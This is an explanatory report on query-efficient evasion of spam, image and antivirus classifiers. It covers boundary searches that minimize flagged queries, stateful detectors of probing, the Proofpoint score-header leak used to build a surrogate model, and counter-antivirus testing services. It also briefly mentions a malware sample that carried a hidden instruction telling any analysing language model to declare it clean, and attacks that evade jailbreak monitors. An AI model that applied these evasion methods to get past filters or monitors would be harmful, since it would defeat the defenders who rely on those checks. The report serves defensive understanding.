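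An attacker should search for the boundary differently when some queries are penalized more than others. Suppose the attacker has a delivered message and a blocked one, with 15 versions in between, each a little closer to the blocked message. The filter blocks every version from some point onward. The first blocked version is equally likely to be any of versions 1 to 16, where version 16 is the original blocked message.

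An attacker who halves the range with each query needs four queries, starting with version 8. Each has an even chance of being blocked, so on average two are accepted and two are blocked. An attacker who moves up from version 1 one version at a time may need many more queries, but stops as soon as one is blocked. A compromise is to test versions 4, 8 and 12 in order until one is blocked, then test the three versions just before it one at a time. If versions 4, 8 and 12 are all accepted, the attacker tests versions 13 to 15 the same way. The table shows the average query total for each method, with an accepted query counted as 1.

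| Method | Accepted | Flagged | Cost if flagged = 1 | Cost if flagged = 5 | Cost if flagged = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 202 |
| Steps of four, then one | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 153 |
| One at a time | 7.5 | 0.94 | 8.4 | 12.2 | 101 |

Halving works best when a blocked query is no worse for the attacker than one that gets through. When being blocked is worse, the attacker does better with tests that will probably get through. All three methods identify the right version among 16, which is four bits of information. Halving yields two bits for each flagged query, while moving one version at a time yields all four bits with at most one flagged query.

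This is a version of the puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, using as few eggs as possible. Lowd and Meek's word-by-word search for a witness pair already works this way, so it makes only one flagged query.

### Fewer flagged queries against image classifiers

Debenedetti and colleagues applied the idea to attacks on image classifiers, which look for a small change to a picture that alters its label. In the existing attacks they measured, at least half of the queries were flagged. They replaced halving with searches that start on the accepted side, and compared how many queries each attack needed to shrink its changes to a given size. The table shows results for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. HopSkipJump, OPT and RayS are existing attacks.

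| Modified attack | Flagged queries divided by | Accepted queries multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, one step at a time | 7.25 | 352 |
| HopSkipJump, one step at a time | 1.56 | 1,419 |
| RayS, one step at a time | 2.37 | 3.42 |
| RayS, large steps then small | 1.77 | 0.92 |

Across all their tests, the most successful versions reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The effect on accepted queries depended on how the original attack worked. OPT and RayS use most of their queries to measure the distance to the boundary, and a search from the accepted side can measure it with one flagged query. HopSkipJump mostly checks whether single points near the boundary get through, and about half of those checks are flagged regardless of their order. To reduce the flagged queries, the researchers had to replace these checks with full distance measurements, which take far more queries. The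 last row of the table shows that an attacker can sometimes reduce both kinds of query. Both modified versions of RayS also stop measuring a distance once it is clear that the new direction is better.

They also attacked a commercial filter for explicit images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another such filter had labelled as explicit with high confidence. The modified RayS needed 79 flagged queries and 311 queries in total, while the original needed 172 flagged queries and 225 in total. If the service suspended accounts after seven violations, an attacker would need about 12 accounts with the modified version instead of 25 with the original.

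Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that this approach gives accepted queries almost no weight. The modified HopSkipJump can make about a million accepted queries for every 100 flagged ones. If an attacker needs a new account after ten violations or 2,400 posts, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts and the accepted ones about 400.

Their own framework minimizes the weighted total. If a flagged query counts c times as much as an accepted one, the attacker tests a point 1/(c+1) of the way from the accepted end to the flagged end. When c is 1, this is ordinary halving. When c is 3, the attacker in the 16-version example would test version 4 first. When c was 1,000, the weighted total for halving was about 2.5 times the total for this search.

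Salmani and colleagues also moved the checks near the boundary slightly to the accepted side, which made flagged answers rarer, and gave those answers more weight. This preserves the efficient part of HopSkipJump that Debenedetti and colleagues had replaced. At cost ratios of 100 and 1,000, this change alone reduced the alterations to the images by about 40% for the same total cost. At ratios of 2 and 5, the framework improved the attacks only slightly. Its versions even made fewer flagged queries than the modified HopSkipJump, which was designed to minimize them.

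### What changes for text

These experiments used images, and text is harder to search in small steps. An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker but can't add a tenth of a word. Even with images, the commercial filter was much harder to evade than the other targets, and Debenedetti and colleagues thought this was probably because it accepted only standard color values, which made the steps coarser. Salmani and colleagues expect their framework to be difficult to adapt to language models because text is discrete. A neural classifier's answer may also switch back and forth several times over a series of word changes, whereas the 16-version example assumes that it changes only once.

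The attacks on text described above would probably do badly if a flagged query carried a much heavier penalty than an accepted one. Someone who deletes words from a blocked message keeps making flagged queries until the attack has almost succeeded. If a spam filter reported scores and an attack on it took 362 queries per message, as the attack on DistilBERT did for IMDB reviews, a limit of seven violations per account would force the attacker to use about 50 accounts for one message.

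PivotAttack has the same problem for a different reason. It looks for words that preserve the original label, so if that label is "spam", the filter flags most of its successful tests. Liang and colleagues criticize earlier attacks for starting with heavily altered text that already has a different label and gradually restoring the original words. That approach may waste queries overall, but the filter would accept more of them. Ranking attacks by flagged queries could therefore give quite different results from their ranking, which allows every attack the same total number of queries.

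Good word attacks are affected too. In First-N, most words fail to get the blocked message delivered, and each failure produces another flagged query.

### Detecting a run of similar queries

Even the reduced query counts may be too high to go unnoticed. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. They compare probing to guessing a password, where most systems lock the account after several failures. They say attack research too often assumes that the defender doesn't watch the queries at all.

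A defender can also look for queries that resemble each other, whether or not the classifier flags them. Eykholt and colleagues tested this on small images with an attack that uses scores. Without a detector, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials, after an average of 63 queries. They then added Blacklight, which compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if it finds a close match. The attack succeeded before the alarm in 24 trials. In the other 76, the alarm came after an average of 17 queries. Against a classifier trained to resist such attacks, the attack succeeded in 13 trials.

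An attacker can try to avoid detection by sending unrelated images between the test images. With 15 rounds of these between attack rounds, the success rate against the more resistant classifier rose only from 13% to 19%. With more than 35, the attacker nearly always succeeded, because the detector no longer stored the earlier test images. The extra images make the attack many times longer, and the attacker has to guess how much the detector stores, with too low a guess exposing the attack.

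Attackers can also spread queries over several accounts, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) includes this among the cases a detector should handle. To catch such attacks, the defender has to compare queries from all users, which could cause false alarms. Eykholt and colleagues found none when they ran Blacklight on about 117,600 photos of landmarks, 10,000 small images and 4,890 voice commands. But these were test collections, and real users may submit the same picture more than once.

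False alarms are a bigger problem for text. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) points out that attackers can reword their queries freely and that ordinary users of language models often send similar requests. Newsletters and receipts also reach thousands of people in almost identical form, so an email filter that treated every run of similar messages as an attack would block a lot of legitimate mail.

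## Evidence from deployed filters

In an experiment, the researcher owns the filter and can read its output directly, but a sender outside the organization has to infer each classification from what the mail system does with a test message. How easy this is depends mostly on how the defender has set up the system.

### How answers reach a sender

| Channel | What the sender learns | How a defender can close it |
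|---|---|---|
| The sender's own account behind the filter | Whether each message reached the inbox | Restrict who can have an account |
| Tracking image | That someone opened the message | Block remote images |
| Error from the receiving server | That the server refused the message | Accept the message and discard it silently |
| Bounce message | That delivery failed, and sometimes the message's headers | Check that the address exists before accepting the message |
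| Score in a header | The filter's number for the message | Remove the header |

A server error arrives during delivery, so the sender knows the result within seconds. A bounce comes later, when a server has accepted a message but can't deliver it, and often includes a copy of the original headers. Neither proves that the filter blocked the message, because the address may not exist.

In 2006, Graham-Cumming argued that preventing all feedback "trivially" defeats an active attack, and he named bounces, server errors and web bugs as the channels to close. His own attack on POPFile, for example, would have failed if the recipient's mail program had blocked remote images. The drawback is that if a filter wrongly blocks an invoice and the server reports no error, the sender assumes the invoice arrived.

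Graham-Cumming's list leaves out email accounts that the sender controls. Anyone can open an account on a public mail service and check whether test messages land in the inbox or the spam folder. The service can't hide the result from a spammer without also hiding it from ordinary users. Cutting off feedback therefore works better for a company that decides who gets a mailbox, because outsiders then have only the indirect channels.

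Researchers examined Cylance's antivirus product and found text that it associated with trusted programs. When they added this text to malicious files, the product classified the files as harmless. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) call this a rediscovery of the good word attack. They explain that it worked because antivirus companies sell their products to home users, which gives anyone enough access to attack them. The researchers found the text by reverse-engineering the product, so the case doesn't show how many queries an attacker would need.

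Raff and colleagues suggest making access harder, for example by requiring a credit card at sign-up, and following up on accounts that don't behave like ordinary customers. A free mail service could do the same, but every extra step at sign-up also burdens legitimate users.

### Scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Proofpoint sells email filtering to organizations, so an outsider usually has no account behind one of its filters. Security researchers Pearce and Landers found that an attacker could still obtain the filter's scores, and presented the attack at the DerbyCon security conference in September 2019. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), they describe their code as a way to steal sets of scored messages and build a "copy-cat model" from them.

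Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how the filter's scores could reach outsiders. The filter added a header with details of its spam scores to each message, mainly so that customers could see the results in their other systems. If someone wrote to a nonexistent address at a customer's organization, the filter could score the message and pass it on to the customer's own mail server. That server found no such recipient and returned a bounce message that still contained the header. An attacker could therefore get a score for any message by sending it to a made-up address.

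An attacker can train a surrogate model on many scored messages to learn which words go with good scores. On Proofpoint's scale, low scores indicated spam, the reverse of the seven-word filter's scale, so a good word raised the score. Pearce and Landers used what they learned from the surrogate to write messages that scored better on the real system.

It is less clear how much mail the attack got delivered. *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2020), a regularly updated catalogue from the US nonprofit MITRE, says the researchers bypassed the live system. MITRE also manages the CVE list of software flaws, and its entry there, *CVE-2019-20634* (March 2020), more cautiously states that an attacker could write emails that receive better scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". Neither the CVE entry nor Proofpoint's reply gives the number of scores collected or messages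 delivered, so the attack's efficiency can't be compared with that of First-N or Best-N.

The CVE entry rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The rating includes a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it reflects the leak of the scores but not any harm from malicious mail that gets through as a result.

### Between passive and active attack

Pearce and Landers's attack wasn't passive, because it relied on scores from the target filter. But it differed from Lowd and Meek's active attacks, in which the attacker keeps querying the real filter until the word list is complete. With a surrogate, an attacker can collect a batch of scores first and then try thousands of wordings on their own computer, where the defender can't see the tests. Only the finished messages have to go through the real filter.

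Someone else could reuse a set of scored messages without sending any queries. They would prepare their attack as a passive attacker does, but with much better information than word frequencies in Reuters articles. If the surrogate is wrong about a message, though, they won't find out until they try that message on the real filter.

Pearce later recommended copying models as a general method. In *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pearce and Severi call it the "most fundamental attack primitive", partly because it gives the attacker control over all the inputs. They rate a label alone as good feedback, a label with a score as better, and scores for every class as best. The places they suggest looking for scores include Proofpoint's headers and a header called Cloud-Spam-Score, which suggests that Proofpoint's product wasn't the only one to expose them.

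### How far Proofpoint's reply answers the finding

Proofpoint confirmed that the flaw affected all versions of its Email Protection product but argued that several other features limited the danger. It addressed the finding directly in some of its arguments, but in others it claimed only that the flaw's effect was reduced.

Recipient verification is the most direct defense. With this setting on, the filter doesn't pass on messages to nonexistent addresses, so the customer's server never returns their scores in a bounce. But customers have to configure it correctly, and it doesn't help if an attacker can see the headers another way, such as through an account inside the organization. Customers can prevent that too by setting the filter not to add the header. Proofpoint listed this step as optional, although it said that removing the header doesn't affect how well the product works. Neither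 change stops an attacker from using scores already collected.

Proofpoint also replied that the vast majority of its customers use a newer engine alongside the one the researchers copied. The newer engine updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so scores collected in bulk from made-up addresses reveal little about how it will treat a real employee's mail. This is a substantial answer for those customers. But the flaw remains for customers who use only the older engine, and Proofpoint's reply doesn't include a test of the attack against both engines together.

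The researchers modeled an interim score, which the product did not use directly to block spam. This limits what an attacker can predict, even if the copy is accurate. Suppose the seven-word filter's score were also interim, and the system then added 0.5 for an unfamiliar sender. "Refinance offer meeting thursday" would have an interim score of −0.1 but a final score of 0.4, so the system would still block it. The attacker would know that "meeting" and "thursday" were the best words to add, but not how far the interim score had to fall.

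Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes. Lowd and Meek's retraining experiments suggest that updates can make an old word list useless, but an update that adds a rule against a new spam campaign may leave most word weights unchanged. Proofpoint didn't say how quickly those weights change. An attacker can also collect new scores while the leak stays open.

The older engine looks only for spam, and Proofpoint doesn't use its scores to detect malware. This reduces the danger from infected attachments, but not from fraudulent messages that contain only text.

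Raff and colleagues consider the case low-risk because the researchers didn't attack the other parts of Proofpoint's detection system. They cite Proofpoint's reply as their evidence, so they didn't independently assess how well those parts would have performed.

### Exercises and crimes in the incident records

MITRE classifies the Proofpoint case as an exercise, meaning a demonstration by researchers. The July 2026 edition of ATLAS contains 68 case studies of attacks on AI systems, including at least 48 exercises and 17 incidents. An incident isn't always a crime. In one, security researchers found that the facial recognition company Clearview AI had left its source code open to anyone who registered an account.

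None of these 17 incidents involves someone probing a spam filter for good words. In the closest one, which Norton Research Group reported in December 2022, attackers tried to evade a commercial detector of phishing websites. The detector combined several image classifiers, each for a different sign of phishing. The attackers altered brand logos by hand, which got their pages past the classifier for imitations of known brands, but other parts of the detector still flagged the pages. The altered logos don't show whether the attackers tested them beforehand or guessed.

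Another attempt looks more like a guess. In June 2025, Check Point Research found a malware prototype containing an instruction for any language model that analyzed it to report that the file contained no malware. The instruction didn't work on the models Check Point tested.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy abilities of its language model Claude. That is an average of about 670 queries per account. The companies weren't trying to get past a filter, but the case shows that having to open thousands of accounts doesn't always stop a well-funded attacker.

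Criminals who want to fool a classifier often use simpler methods than computing gradients, which show how a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, in which researchers from universities and industry looked for real attackers who had used gradients to craft an attack and couldn't identify any.

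*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't normally query these systems, and simple changes made without feedback are the most practical attack, according to the paper. But anyone with an account can test a spam filter. Lowd and Meek's attacks don't need gradients, so the lack of evidence for gradient attacks doesn't rule out spammers sending test messages.

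Raff and colleagues argue that attacks on machine learning are improbable in most businesses. They rated nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge, using their own judgment rather than a count of attacks. They consider evasion "realistic" but of low probability for an attacker who can only submit inputs and see the results. If the attacker also knows some details of the system, as they think was the case with Proofpoint, they rate the probability as medium.

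They also calculate when a business should accept lower accuracy in exchange for resistance to attack. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of its decisions that involve an attack. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the resistant model is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs. If all errors cost the same and the resistant model costs nothing extra to build, it is worth using when its accuracy is no more than A × p below the ordinary model's. With A at 95% and p at 1%, the resistant model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

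A spam filter may face far more attacks than that, because many of the messages it checks come from people trying to get past it. If p were 10%, the resistant model could lose as much as 9.5 percentage points of accuracy and still be worthwhile. A conclusion about most businesses may therefore not apply to mail providers.

### Paying for private tests

There is better evidence that criminals test malware against antivirus software. Counter-antivirus services let malware authors check, before releasing a file, whether antivirus products detect it. One of the largest was Scan4You, which started in 2009 and went offline in May 2017 after its operators were arrested.

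Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* reports that the service tested each file against more than 35 antivirus engines. A single scan cost $0.15, while a $30 monthly subscription covered 100,000 scans, or 0.03 cents each. Scanning files is different from testing emails, but the prices show how cheap automated testing can be. An average run of Best-N against either Hotmail filter would have fit within one month's subscription.

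The antivirus company Trend Micro estimated that Scan4You earned about $15,000 a month in 2013, and thought this might later have doubled or tripled. The estimate leaves the number of scans very uncertain. If all the revenue came from single scans, customers ran 100,000 a month. If it all came from subscriptions, there were 500 subscribers, who could have run up to 50 million a month.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, the service had at least thousands of users. One customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million credit and debit card numbers. Another built Scan4You's tests into Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected over 11 million computers, so that Citadel's users could run tests without visiting the Scan4You website.

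These customers paid for secrecy as well as scan results. Legitimate scanning services such as VirusTotal share the files they receive with security companies, so a criminal who tests malware there gives the defenders a copy. Scan4You promised not to share anything, and its operators ran the antivirus products on their own virtual machines, usually with reporting to the manufacturers turned off. Having a file detected there therefore did the attacker no harm, unlike having a test message flagged by a mail provider.

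The secrecy didn't extend to web addresses, because Scan4You checked whether Trend Micro had blocked a customer's malicious site by querying Trend Micro's own servers. *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* describes how Trend Micro watched these checks for years. Customers usually checked an address just before starting a campaign, so Trend Micro could often block it before it was used. A spammer who tests messages on a public mail service takes the same risk, because the provider runs the filter and can see every test.

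Demand continued after Scan4You closed. On May 27, 2025, US authorities seized four websites in coordination with Dutch and Finnish police. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* identifies one as AVCheck, which Dutch police called one of the largest counter-antivirus services in international use. The others offered crypting, which disguises malware to make it harder for antivirus programs to detect. Crypting services cost between $15 and $1,000, depending on how many times the customer wants to test the malware. The Record gives no separate price or number of scans for AVCheck.

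The US Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* explains that criminals use the two kinds of service together to make malware undetectable. A malware author can disguise a file, test it, and disguise it again if an antivirus product still recognizes it. The author needs only one version that gets through and doesn't have to know why the others failed. The services show that criminals will pay for private queries, but not that customers worked out the weights of individual features, let alone of words in a spam filter.

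### Why quiet probing is hard to count

Public records over-represent attacks that researchers published or defenders detected. Norton's researchers found the altered logos in the logs of a detector that had flagged the pages, and Trend Micro noticed Scan4You because its checks reached the company's servers. A spammer who sends test messages to their own account may look like any other user receiving mail. If the provider doesn't notice, or closes the account without publishing anything, the attack won't appear in a catalogue such as ATLAS. The small number of recorded cases therefore doesn't show whether probing is rare or common.

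Scan4You's shutdown left the same uncertainty. Trend Micro expected Scan4You's customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major competitor still online, but saw no significant increase in the number of web addresses checked there. The company concluded that most of them had stopped using public testing services. Some experienced criminals, including the Estonian click fraud gang Rove Digital, already had private ones. Trend Micro's data could not distinguish customers who had stopped testing from those who had set up their own tests without contacting its servers.
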